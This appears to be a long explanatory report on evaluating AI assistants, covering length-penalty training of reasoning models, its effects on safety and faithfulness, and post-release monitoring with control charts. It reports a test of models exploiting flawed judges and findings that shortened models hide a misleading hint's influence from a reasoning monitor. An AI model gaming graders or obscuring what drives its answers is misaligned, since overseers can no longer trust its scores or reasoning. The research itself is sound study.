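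*Cura 1T* (2026) describes a medical model whose developers tested each round of training on HealthBench and kept or reversed the round according to the results. One round raised the score on a professional version of the test from 0.503 to 0.601, but they reversed it because the model had become much worse on some of the questions. This was sensible quality control, but after several such decisions, the final score of 0.662 partly reflects selection for doing well on HealthBench. A buyer would need a different test for independent evidence of the model's quality.

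A quality measure becomes unreliable sooner when people use it often and see detailed results. A vendor that receives every rating after every update can learn far more about how to raise its score than one that receives only a single pass-or-fail rejection a year.

Quality measures stay useful longer if the clinic rotates them. It could keep a pool of measures, use two or three each year, and retire any that have been used to decide a contract. Quality would be harder to track over time, because this year's score would not be comparable with last year's, but running the old and new measures together for a few months would help. Rotation also works poorly with a small pool because a vendor can prepare for every measure in it, though this does little harm if the pool covers most of what patients need.

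Secrecy goes further by hiding the measure from the people being judged. Bevan and Hood thought that publishing targets and performance as events unfolded had made gaming worse in England. But the ratings were effective in large part because they were public. Bevan and Hamblin describe an experiment with 24 Wisconsin hospitals, in which hospitals whose quality scores were made public made significantly greater efforts to improve than hospitals that received their scores privately. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because vendors can learn something about the measure by seeing which contracts the clinic renews.

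Judging a vendor on an undisclosed measure can also be unfair. The vendor can't plan for the measure, challenge it if it's badly designed, or know whether the clinic chose it afterward to justify a decision. The vendor may have cut something it reasonably believed the clinic didn't value. One compromise is to follow school exams, where students know the syllabus but not the questions. The clinic could state in the contract which aspects of care it will check and how it will draw the sample, and keep only the cases secret. After scoring, it could show the vendor the cases and hear objections. A bad result on a measure the contract doesn't mention could prompt an investigation, but shouldn't by itself reduce the vendor's pay.

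Outside auditors can hold the secret cases and check the records. English hospitals supplied much of the data the government used to rate them, and nobody audited it systematically. In 2002, auditors spot-checked 41 hospital organizations and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. An earlier investigation found that nine organizations had improperly altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Five of the nine cases became known only after pressure from outsiders.

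Software may be able to do some of this work. *Checking the Checkers* reports a test in which an AI agent, unaware of the judges' flaws, audited training runs and flagged all six in which the model had exploited a flaw.

Auditors are useful only if they don't benefit from a good score. Bevan and Hood doubted the credibility of England's inspectorates because most had only limited independence from government. In the Soviet Union, officials who supervised factories had a stake in the same production figures as the managers, so they tolerated or even encouraged gaming. A clinic that pays its auditor from the money the assistant saves would create a similar problem.

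## Language models trained to reason in fewer tokens

Researchers who train a model with a length penalty can compare it with the original on the same questions, but most have checked only whether the answers stay correct, usually in mathematics. Two studies from 2026 also looked for other losses and found some that didn't show up in accuracy scores.

Long reasoning costs money and delays the reply, and much of it may be unnecessary. In *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhu and Li (2025) describe "overthinking", in which a model writes long, repetitive reasoning even for trivial questions. They cite Chen and colleagues, who found that a model's first solution is usually correct, so its later checks add little.

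The simplest way to shorten a model's reasoning is to stop it at a token limit and make it answer. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why this works badly. A model with a limit of 2,000 tokens used 453 of them to understand the problem, ran out before it found its mistake, and gave a wrong answer. After training with a length limit, the model used 166 tokens on that step and solved the problem. Training can therefore teach a model to reason better within a small token limit, if the reward is well designed.

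### Three ways to reward short reasoning

Hou and colleagues use a hard token limit:

reward = 1 if the first L tokens contain a correct answer, and 0 otherwise

They set L at 4,000 tokens and in some runs then lowered it to 3,000 and 2,000, so that the model could adapt gradually.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, give the model a target length instead. Each training question comes with an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, drawn at random from 100 to 4,000. In the version called L1-Exact, the reward is:

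reward = correctness − α × |target − length|

Correctness is 1 or 0, and α is 0.0003, so missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3. (In Xie and colleagues' run, 200 tokens were enough to cancel out a correct answer.) A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a maximum:

reward = correctness × [0.5 + α × (target − length)], kept between 0 and 1

A correct answer of exactly the target length earns 0.5, a shorter one earns more, and a wrong one earns nothing.

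The third design compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same problem. The Kimi Team, the developers of the Kimi k1.5 model, introduced it in 2025. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, give the formula:

reward = correctness + β × length score

length score = 0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

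The shortest answer in the group gets a length score of 0.5 and the longest gets −0.5. Wrong answers can lose points for being long but never gain any for being short.

The table shows each reward for answers to one problem, with a limit of 4,000 tokens, a target of 3,000 and, for simplicity, a β of 1. The shortest answer in the group is 1,000 tokens long and the longest is 5,000.

| Answer | Hard limit | Target length (L1-Exact) | Relative length |
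|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, 5,000 tokens | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | 0 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

A hard limit does not reward shortening answers that already fit within it. The relative reward always favors the shortest correct answer, so it keeps rewarding shorter answers however brief they become. L1-Exact penalizes answers that are too short as much as those that are too long, so whoever sets the target length decides how many tokens to save.

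The South Korean company Naver has also used these rewards to train a model. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), Naver trained the model for about 300 steps with the L1-Exact reward and then about 100 with L1-Max, using targets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

### Shorter reasoning without a loss of accuracy

The best results for length penalties come from *DLER*, which trained two versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, with a hard limit of 4,000 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter version's average output fell 69%, from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and its accuracy rose on all five sets of mathematics problems, by 0.2 to 4.1 percentage points. The 1.5-billion-parameter version wrote 77% fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose by 2.6 to 8.5 points.

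Earlier attempts with hard limits had often reduced accuracy. The researchers blame the training method and identify three faults in it.

The standard method rescales rewards within each group of answers to the same question. A strict token limit cuts off many answers, which makes the rescaled rewards noisy because the groups are small. Rescaling across the whole batch of questions improved accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems by about 3% at the same answer length.

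The second fault is that the standard method limits how much a single update can raise the probability of any token. The limit affected only about 1% of tokens, but many of them were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that start a new line of reasoning. The researchers raised the limit so that the model would keep exploring.

The third fault is that the model learned nothing from many questions. At the start of training, all 16 of its answers earned zero on nearly half the questions, mostly because they were too long. Later, the model answered about 40% of the questions correctly every time, and these easy questions pushed it toward reasoning that was too brief for harder ones. The researchers dropped both kinds and drew new questions.

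These corrections helped but did not remove every loss. When the researchers trained Nemotron-8B, a stronger model, its answers became 55% shorter, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They attribute the drop to the limited quality of public training data. They recovered the lost accuracy and kept most of the reduction in length by adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes from training, scaled down, to the original model. They also found that once the training method was sound, changing the length penalty only traded accuracy against length.

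As in Ling and colleagues' study, some of the accuracy gain probably comes from the extra training. Hou and colleagues' results suggest how much the extra training matters. They applied the same method to three models, lowering the limit in stages from 4,000 to 2,000 tokens, and measured average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Starting model | Tokens per answer | Average accuracy |
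|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 → 3,574 | 56.8% → 57.4% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 5,914 → 3,370 | 65.7% → 63.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 8,763 → 4,494 | 85.6% → 82.4% |

All the models except the first had already been through reinforcement learning. DeepScaleR is the first model after another team trained it with reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy to 65.7%. The first model's accuracy may therefore have held steady because a gain from reinforcement learning offset a loss from shorter reasoning. QwQ-32B lost 1.3 points on the easier MATH-500 problems and 6.3 on AIME 2024, so an average over mostly easy questions would understate the loss.

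Hou and colleagues also favored short answers when choosing which version of each model to keep. They took the version with the shortest answers among those whose accuracy on a separate set of problems had fallen by no more than a tenth. Some of the loss may come from this rule.

A fairer comparison would give the baseline the same extra training without the length reward. Aggarwal and Welleck come close to doing this. Their baseline was a version of the same model trained without a target length. L1-Exact scored about 1% below the baseline, and L1-Max matched it. However, the baseline was trained with a maximum of 4,000 tokens, so its training also favored shorter answers to some extent.

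Other researchers adjust the reward to each question. *SmartThinker* (2026) estimates the best length for each question during training, on the grounds that accuracy tends to peak at an intermediate length. It reports answers up to 52.6% shorter and accuracy up to 16.6% higher, though these two figures may come from different tests.

### Safety, missing information and other languages

In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models with shortened reasoning had lost anything besides accuracy. They compared each model with its own baseline, using the same prompts, settings and automated judges for both.

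They used four tests. HarmBench has 400 harmful requests, and the score is the share of responses that a safety model, Llama Guard 3, classes as safe. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task a model completes when it can use tools, so a lower score is better. FaithEval contains questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer and checks whether the model responds that the answer is missing. MMLU-ProX measures accuracy on academic questions in 29 languages. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, the model they tried the most methods on.

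| Version | Safe responses (HarmBench) | Harmful tasks completed (AgentHarm) | Admits it can't answer (FaithEval) | Multilingual accuracy (MMLU-ProX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68.8% | 55.5% | 75.8% | 65.9% |
| L1-Exact | 58.8% | 61.7% | 79.0% | 68.2% |
| L1-Max | 58.0% | 61.3% | 76.2% | 67.2% |
| Instruction to be concise | 63.0% | 52.0% | 73.4% | 69.0% |
| TokenSkip, which removes less important tokens | 65.3% | 54.3% | 75.0% | 60.3% |
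| Zeng and colleagues' own method | 65.0% | 55.4% | 75.0% | 65.6% |

With L1-Exact, unsafe responses rose from 125 to 165 out of 400. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a confidence interval for the increase of about 3 to 17 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the model improved at multilingual questions and at indicating when it couldn't answer, so a developer who had tested only those abilities would have concluded that the training improved the model.

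The damage also depends on the starting model. On DeepScaleR-1.5B, L1-Exact hardly changed the share of safe responses, which was only 21.5% to begin with, but it reduced the share of unanswerable questions the model recognized from 51.0% to 34.6%. A developer therefore can't assume that a method found harmless on one model will be harmless on another.

Zeng and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the safety losses. Training for brevity may overwrite earlier safety training, or a model that reasons less may have less chance to notice that a request is harmful. Their results don't show which is right. The instruction to be concise fits neither explanation well. It involves no training, and on HarmBench it made the reasoning 29% longer, yet safe responses fell by 5.8 points. A drop of that size could be chance, but if it is real, shorter reasoning doesn't explain every loss.

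The safety scores are fairly reliable for judgments of this kind. Llama Guard agreed with human reviewers on 463 of 513 sampled responses, with a kappa of 0.80, compared with less than 0.3 for the physicians at Penda. But a response can be rated safe without being a refusal. Yang, Cao and colleagues found in *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) that when models compressed in other ways seemed safer, they had often just become less able to carry out harmful requests.

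### A score that can hide the loss

To compare methods across different models, Zeng and colleagues combine quality and length in an efficiency score:

E = (quality ÷ baseline quality)² × √(baseline length ÷ length)

A score above 1 is a "net benefit" by their definition, and a score below 1 is a net loss. Squaring the quality ratio and taking the square root of the length ratio gives quality more weight than length.

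On HarmBench, L1-Exact's quality fell from 68.8% to 58.8% and its length from 682 tokens to 553, so E is 0.81. On the multilingual test, E is 1.39. Averaging the two gives 1.10, which would make the model look better overall despite 40 more unsafe responses. Zeng and colleagues therefore report a separate score for each test.

Separate scores for quality and length still allow token savings to make up for lost quality. A model that loses 10% of its quality and writes a quarter as many tokens scores 0.9² × √4 = 1.62. At that length, a model could lose 29% of its quality and still match the original model's score of 1.

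This affects one of the study's own results. On QwQ-32B-Preview, the O1-Pruner method halved the reasoning on HarmBench, and safe responses fell from 64.2% to 54.2%. The efficiency score is 1.02. Zeng and colleagues note that this is a single observation but say the method may offer a favorable balance at this size, which a buyer who cares about safety would probably dispute.

The score also works poorly when failures are rare. If safe responses fall from 99% to 98%, the number of unsafe ones doubles, but the squared quality ratio falls by only 2%. Cutting length by about 4% would offset this.

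Zeng and colleagues tried nine combinations of exponents to check whether their choice mattered, and 96% of the scores stayed on the same side of 1 as in the original version. Their comparisons are therefore fairly stable, but that doesn't justify letting saved tokens offset unsafe responses. Other scores give even more weight to brevity. Zhu and Li describe one that divides squared accuracy by length. It would more than triple if a model's accuracy fell by 10% and it used a quarter of the tokens.

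Zeng and colleagues also recommend reporting the change in percentage points next to the efficiency score, which solves much of the problem. A buyer could then apply a non-inferiority margin to each test. If the margin for safe responses were 3 points, L1-Exact would fail no matter how many tokens it saved.

### A method with smaller losses

Zeng and colleagues also tried to shorten reasoning without these losses. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred response in each pair more likely, and selected pairs in which the preferred response was both shorter and better.

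On two sets of mathematics problems, the resulting version of Qwen3-8B used 19.3% fewer reasoning tokens and was about as accurate as before. The share of safe responses on HarmBench fell by 3.8 points instead of 10, and the other three scores stayed within a point of the baseline. For two other models, the share of safe responses rose.

The smaller loss on Qwen3-8B is partly due to smaller savings. On HarmBench, DPO shortened the reasoning by 5%, compared with 19% for L1-Exact. On two sets of AIME problems, reasoning became 4.5% and 6.7% longer, and accuracy fell by 3.3 points on each, or one problem in 30. The test of safe responses was too small to show that safety had held, because the confidence interval includes losses of around 10 points. Zeng and colleagues present the method as evidence that careful shortening is feasible, but acknowledge that they can't tell whether the choice of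 pairs or the training method explains the result.

### Answers that become less predictable

People who supervise a model may read its reasoning to learn why it gave an answer, so a length penalty could do harm by making the reasoning less informative. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this with the three rewards described earlier. They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics and ran the L1-trained models at targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which gave 15 settings to compare with the original models.

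They first measured faithfulness, meaning how well the reasoning helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, the model judges from a description whether a patient has diabetes. Other language models see its answer and predict what it will say about a similar patient, once with the reasoning and once without:

faithfulness = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

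For the original Olmo3-7B, predictions across seven tasks were right 64.2% of the time without the reasoning and 77.9% with it, so the reasoning provided 38% of the possible improvement. After L1 training, that figure was about 21%.

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. In most of these, it fell mainly because the models became less consistent, giving different answers when asked the same question again. Even an honest explanation can't help an observer predict an answer that varies by chance. Changes in faithfulness correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

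The diabetes task shows how this happens. The original Olmo3-7B relied on blood glucose, answering yes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes 91% of the time for patients in the diabetic range, about half the time for those in the prediabetic range, and a quarter of the time for those with normal glucose. Its consistency, the share of ten repeated answers that matched its most common one, fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and its faithfulness fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. The model's reasoning still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably.

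A clinic could easily miss this problem, because each reply might look reasonable to a reviewer even if two patients with the same symptoms got different advice. However, consistent answers can still be wrong. The study compares a model's answers with each other, so it doesn't establish how many patients the model would have misdiagnosed.

Shortening the reasoning didn't always reduce faithfulness. The relative reward cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65%, and its faithfulness rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. The hard limit shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 42% and Olmo3-7B's by 29% without reducing faithfulness. The trained models also became more consistent on some tasks. Qwen3-8B's consistency rose from 84.2% to between 90% and 95% on a task that involved predicting whether breast cancer would return.

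### Detecting the influence of a misleading hint

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured monitorability, which is how well a second model that reads only the reasoning can detect that something in the prompt changed the answer. They scored it from 0 to 1 in two situations.

In the first, the prompt revealed the user's own opinions, and the model might adjust its advice to match them. Monitorability hardly changed, and no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. The trained models usually still mentioned the user's views, which takes only a sentence.

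In the second, the researchers added a misleading hint to medical exam questions, such as a claim that most of the doctor's colleagues favored a particular wrong answer. Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. But with L1 at a target of 512 tokens, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The loss depended more on how much the training had shortened a model's reasoning than on its final length.

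The responses obscured the hint's influence in two ways. With the 512-token target, the second model classified 40% of Qwen3-8B's responses that gave the suggested answer as ignoring the hint, compared with 6% for the original model. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the hint but presented it as agreeing with its own clinical argument.

Some trained models also followed the hints more often. A claim that doctors most often made a certain diagnosis raised the original Olmo3-7B's chance of choosing it by 25 percentage points, and by 39 points after training with the relative reward. This matters more for patients than monitorability does, because the advice itself gets worse.

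### What to test besides accuracy

Mathematics scores are a poor measure of the other abilities users depend on, so a buyer of a model with shortened reasoning should test those abilities directly and report each result separately. For the clinic, these might include refusing dangerous requests, asking for missing information, answering in the languages its patients speak, and resisting a patient's mistaken guess about a diagnosis.

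The clinic should also run each test message several times. One run of each can give a good estimate of average adherence, but it can't show whether the assistant gives the same patient different advice on different days. Zhu and Li mention a benchmark, ICBench, that measures a model's inconsistency before and after its reasoning is shortened.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that the length of reasoning mainly affects accuracy on questions that a model can solve some of the time. A harmful cut in reasoning may therefore have no visible effect if the test consists mostly of prescription renewals that any version handles correctly, or of cases that none can handle. Kübler and colleagues' method of keeping only questions with varying results would help here too.

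The clinic also needs to check the savings on its own messages. Aggarwal and Welleck's models missed their target lengths by about 3% on mathematics but by 20–40% on other subjects. *To Think or Not to Think* found that rewarding short answers can make a model's outputs longer.

Nearly all the evidence on accuracy, safety and faithfulness comes from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, because researchers can download and retrain them. Zhu and Li report that small DeepSeek models and QwQ are the most common choices. Larger commercial models might have less unnecessary reasoning to remove, or might keep their other abilities better during training, but results for small models can't show whether either is true.

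The tests also leave out most long tasks in which a model acts through tools. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered a benchmark that hides a harmful side task inside a longer job, but in early trials even 32-billion-parameter models couldn't complete its tasks reliably enough to test. There is little evidence so far on whether the clinic's staff could still spot a bad decision from the shortened reasoning of an assistant that books appointments and orders medical tests.

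## Detecting quality loss after release

Tests before release cover only the tasks, settings and conversations that the testers thought to include. After release, users bring new ones, and the company keeps changing the product, often by altering the instructions and software around the model without changing the model. Monitoring has to catch the resulting losses in quality.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

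In spring 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and editing software, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three separate changes, all intended to save time or tokens.

| Change | Release | Results of tests before release | Fix or reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | Slightly worse results and much less delay on most tasks | April 7 |
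| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 | Passed code reviews, automated tests and use by staff | April 10 |
| Instruction to be brief | April 16 | No losses in several weeks of testing | April 20 |

Claude Code's reasoning effort setting controls how long the model thinks. The default had been high, but some users found that the model thought so long that the screen seemed frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, then restored the higher default after more complaints.

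The second change concerned the model's earlier reasoning, which normally stays in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. Claude Code stores a processed copy of the conversation to reduce the computation needed for the next reply, but the copy expires during a long break. Anthropic wanted to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back, so that there would be less to process again. Because of a bug, the software went on deleting reasoning at every later turn. The model had less and less record of its reasons, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices. The change probably increased total computation, because the deletions also kept the software from reusing stored text. Anthropic believes this lack of reuse is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

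In the third change, Anthropic instructed the model to write at most 25 words between actions and 100 in its final reply, unless the task needed more detail. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both the Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. The company doesn't report how many evaluations it ran or how uncertain the 3% is. The largest drop among many evaluations can be partly luck, though that is less likely when two models show the same drop.

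Anthropic said its aim was mainly speed. Many users suspected that the company was rationing scarce computing power. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reports that Anthropic denied any connection between the changes and compute constraints. However, the company told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, that demand had stretched its infrastructure, especially at peak hours. Outsiders can't determine the motive, which matters for trust, but the same monitoring would detect the quality loss either way.

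### Why the tests missed the losses

The tasks in the tests didn't represent what users did. The brevity instruction passed the evaluations that Anthropic ran before release but failed one from the broader set. Many employees were also using a version of Claude Code built for testing new features, so their experience was a poor guide to the public's.

A lower default does little harm if people raise it for difficult work, but most users kept the medium default even after Anthropic added notices reminding them that they could change it. A company that changes a default should therefore measure quality as if nobody will change it back, including on the hardest tasks.

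Short tests miss bugs that occur only in long sessions. The deletion bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a test that finishes a fresh conversation in minutes would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week.

The changes also overlapped from March 26 to April 7, when some users had lower reasoning effort, some had the deletion bug and some had both. Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation.

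Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a similar earlier case, in which three server bugs made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Engineers had checked the changes with benchmarks, spot checks and small "canary" groups of users who received them first. The benchmarks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. One bug at first affected only 0.8% of requests to one model. If a similar bug ruined 0.8% of the clinic's replies, adherence would fall by about 0.7 points, and a weekly audit of 400 cases would contain about three bad replies.

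After the 2026 case, the company promised that more employees would use the exact public version of Claude Code, and that every change to its standing instructions would go through a broad set of evaluations for each model. Any change that might make the model less intelligent would also run for a while before wider release (a "soak period") and roll out gradually.

### Complaints as evidence

Users found these losses before Anthropic detected them in its tests. The company started to investigate in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. Anthropic says the fixes were possible because people sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples.

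The number of complaints is much weaker evidence than their content. Use of Anthropic's products was growing rapidly that spring, so complaints would have increased even if quality had held. Axios mentions that users may also have begun to notice the tool's flaws as they got used to it. Publicity brings in more complaints too. In 2023, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 worse, and OpenAI denied having made significant changes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

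Dividing complaints by the number of cases corrects for growth, but the rate is still noisy. The clinic handles about 1,900 messages a week. Suppose 1% of them lead to a complaint, always because of a departure from the guideline, which makes 19 complaints a week. If departures rise from 8% to 9.5%, complaints rise to about 23, but chance alone often moves a weekly count by 4. The clinic would learn more by reading the complaints and grouping them by the problem they describe. If five patients report that the assistant forgot what they had said the day before, engineers have a specific failure to reproduce.

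Some users of Claude Code measured the decline. Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 actions and found that the model had shifted from researching the code first to editing it first. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that the symptoms she reported closely match the causes Anthropic found, though Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her analysis. Session logs are better evidence than memory because they show what the model did before anyone complained. But they compare different periods, so a change in the work could explain part of the shift.

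Other figures from the time are less useful. Nolan cites tests by the security company Veracode as a sign of the decline. Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of the coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and 50% for the cheaper Sonnet 4.5. These rates are nearly identical, and because they come from different models, they can't isolate the effect of changes to Claude Code.

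Complaints are likely to be less effective at revealing quality loss for the clinic than they were for Anthropic. A programmer finds out quickly when code doesn't run, but a patient may never learn that the assistant should have asked another question. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ made a similar point about automated work, where nobody notices a drop in quality until several tasks later.

### Klarna's customer-service assistant

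Klarna, a Swedish payments company, published both cost and quality measures for its AI assistant, but people still argued about whether quality had fallen. In February 2024, a month after launch, Klarna said the assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. OpenAI, whose technology Klarna used, repeated the figures. Klarna also reported that customer satisfaction matched that for human agents, repeat inquiries had dropped 25%, and customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11. It expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million that year.

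These measures are loosely paired, but they don't compare the same cases, because the assistant took many simple questions, such as whether a payment had gone through. In *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (March, 2025), chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski says that satisfaction depends on the type of task, with AI often handling basic ones more efficiently and skilled people doing better on complex problems. Equal averages could therefore hide worse service for customers with complex problems. Some of the improvement may also reflect a weak starting point, since Siemiatkowski admitted that Klarna's automated phone menus and help pages had not been especially good. Repeat inquiries can also fall because customers give up, a weakness this measure shares with containment.

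In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (interview reproduced in The Star, *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, 2025). Klarna was testing a new kind of human agent who could log in and work remotely, starting with two people. Many headlines presented this as the failure of the AI assistant.

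About a week later, he told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that the assistant was taking on more work, equivalent to that of about 800 agents. Klarna again reported customer satisfaction equal to that of human agents, 25% fewer repeat inquiries and a drop in resolution time from eleven minutes to two. Either the service had barely changed in 15 months or the company was repeating its old figures.

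Observer's *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report* (2025) reports that by November 2025 Siemiatkowski put the savings at $60 million. In Semafor's *Klarna on the fight for 'top of wallet'* (2026), he says the assistant now does the work of about 850 agents and that the media misunderstood his remark about quality. He says he meant that Klarna had long judged customer service mainly by its cost, and that it needed better human agents because talking to a person would become a premium service. Customer Experience Dive reports his claim that satisfaction with the new agents is "through the roof", but gives no number.

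His later explanation fits part of the original interview, in which he spoke about investing in human support. It also suits a company that wants to defend a prominent AI project. Klarna's published figures aren't enough to tell which reading is right. To find out, Klarna would have to assign similar questions at random to the assistant and to human agents, and report the results separately for simple and complex problems. The case is weak evidence either way on whether the AI lowered quality.

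### Staged release with a control group

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small random group of users and keeps the rest on the old one. It widens the release if the new version does no harm. Because both groups use the product in the same weeks, comparing them is more reliable than comparing this month with last month.

The clinic should assign each patient to one version, because assigning messages individually would mix the two versions within a conversation and could hide a fault that builds up over time. The first stage also has to last long enough for patients to come back after a break. If the clinic is introducing several changes at once, it can randomize each change separately. Patients then get different combinations of the changes, including none, so the clinic can estimate the effect of each.

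Suppose the clinic gives a new version to a fifth of its patients and audits 200 random cases a week from each group. After four weeks, it could reliably detect a fall of about 4 points. For a fall of 1.5 points, it would need about 28 weeks to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. A staged release therefore protects well against serious faults, but a small loss will usually go undetected, so the clinic has to keep auditing after everyone has the new version.

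### Control charts

A random audit of live cases gives the clinic a weekly adherence score. The sample should come from all conversations, including long ones and those that patients abandoned. A control chart then shows whether a low score falls outside the usual variation. The simplest kind raises an alarm when a single score falls more than three standard errors below the target.

With 400 audited cases and a target of 92%, the standard error is 1.36 points:

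√(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.0136

The chart's lower limit is about 87.9%. If true adherence falls to 90.5%, a weekly score will be below the limit only about 4% of the time, so the chart will take 25 weeks on average to raise an alarm. By then the assistant will have departed from the guideline in about 720 additional cases. Doubling the audit to 800 cases a week would shorten the delay to about 11 weeks but take twice as much of the reviewers' time.

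This chart is slow to show a fall because it compares each week's score with the limit separately. Ten scores in a row between 90% and 91% would be strong evidence of a fall, but none of them would cross the limit.

### Cumulative sums

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the weekly shortfalls. To detect a fall, the clinic calculates:

new sum = previous sum + (target − this week's score) ÷ standard error − k

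If the result is negative, the clinic resets it to zero. The allowance, k, keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. A common choice for k is half the fall the clinic wants to detect, measured in standard errors. The chart signals a shift when the sum exceeds a limit, h, which JMP, a maker of statistical software, calls the decision interval.

A fall of 1.5 points is about 1.1 standard errors, so the clinic might set k at 0.5 and h at 5. Each week, it would subtract 0.68 percentage points from the shortfall, add the result to a running sum, and raise an alarm when the sum passes 6.8. Weekly scores of 90.5%, 91.5% and 89% would take the sum to 0.82, 0.64 and 2.96. If true adherence is 90.5%, the sum grows by about 0.8 a week on average and usually reaches the limit within a few months.

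SAS, another statistical software company, describes how to choose h and k using the average run length, the expected number of samples before an alarm. This number should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real shift. The table gives approximate values for the clinic.

| Chart | Average delay in detecting a fall to 90.5% | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, limit of 3 standard errors | 25 weeks | 14 years |
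| Single score, limit of 2 standard errors | 5 weeks | 10 months |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 9 weeks | 18 years |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 7 weeks | 6 years |
| CUSUM, h = 3 | 5–6 weeks | 2 years |

With h at 5, the cumulative sum detects the fall in about a third of the time that the three-standard-error chart takes, without more false alarms. It is also faster than doubling the audit. Lowering h to 3 detects the fall another three or four weeks sooner, but makes false alarms about eight times as frequent. That may be tolerable for one measure, but if the clinic charted ten unrelated measures this way, it would have a false alarm roughly every three months, and the staff might start to ignore the alarms. These figures are based on normally distributed weekly scores, and false alarms would be somewhat more common in practice.

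The ordinary chart is better at detecting sudden, large losses. If adherence dropped to 85%, the ordinary chart would almost certainly raise an alarm in the first week, while the cumulative sum with h at 5 would do so only about 40% of the time. The two charts use the same audit, so the clinic can run both.

The clinic can also start the sum above zero after each release, since that is when a fault is most likely. JMP's *Statistical Details for Average Run Length* (2026) calls this a head start. If the fall began with the release, starting at half of h would shorten the delay from 9 weeks to between 5 and 6. The head start adds few false alarms.

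A wrong target can do more damage than a badly chosen limit. If true adherence had always been 91.5% but the clinic had estimated it at 92%, the chart with h at 5 would raise a false alarm after a little over a year on average, instead of 18 years. If the clinic approved the new assistant knowing that adherence would be 90.5%, because the loss was within its non-inferiority margin, the target should be 90.5%. With a higher target, the chart will eventually signal a loss that the managers have already accepted.

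Harder cases or stricter reviewers can lower the score as much as a worse assistant can, so the clinic can't tell the cause from an alarm alone. If it keeps a small group of patients on the old version, it can chart the difference in scores between the two groups, which rules out most of these other explanations. This chart takes longer to show a drop in quality because each group has fewer audited cases.

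### Reversing a change early

Even nine weeks is a long time to leave a harmful change in place, so the clinic sometimes has to act before the evidence is conclusive. It can compare what a week of waiting is expected to cost with what the change saves. The new assistant saves about $19,000 a week. If adherence has really fallen by 1.5 points, it also causes about 29 additional departures from the guideline. The clinic should go back to the old assistant when:

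probability of the loss × additional departures × cost per departure > weekly savings

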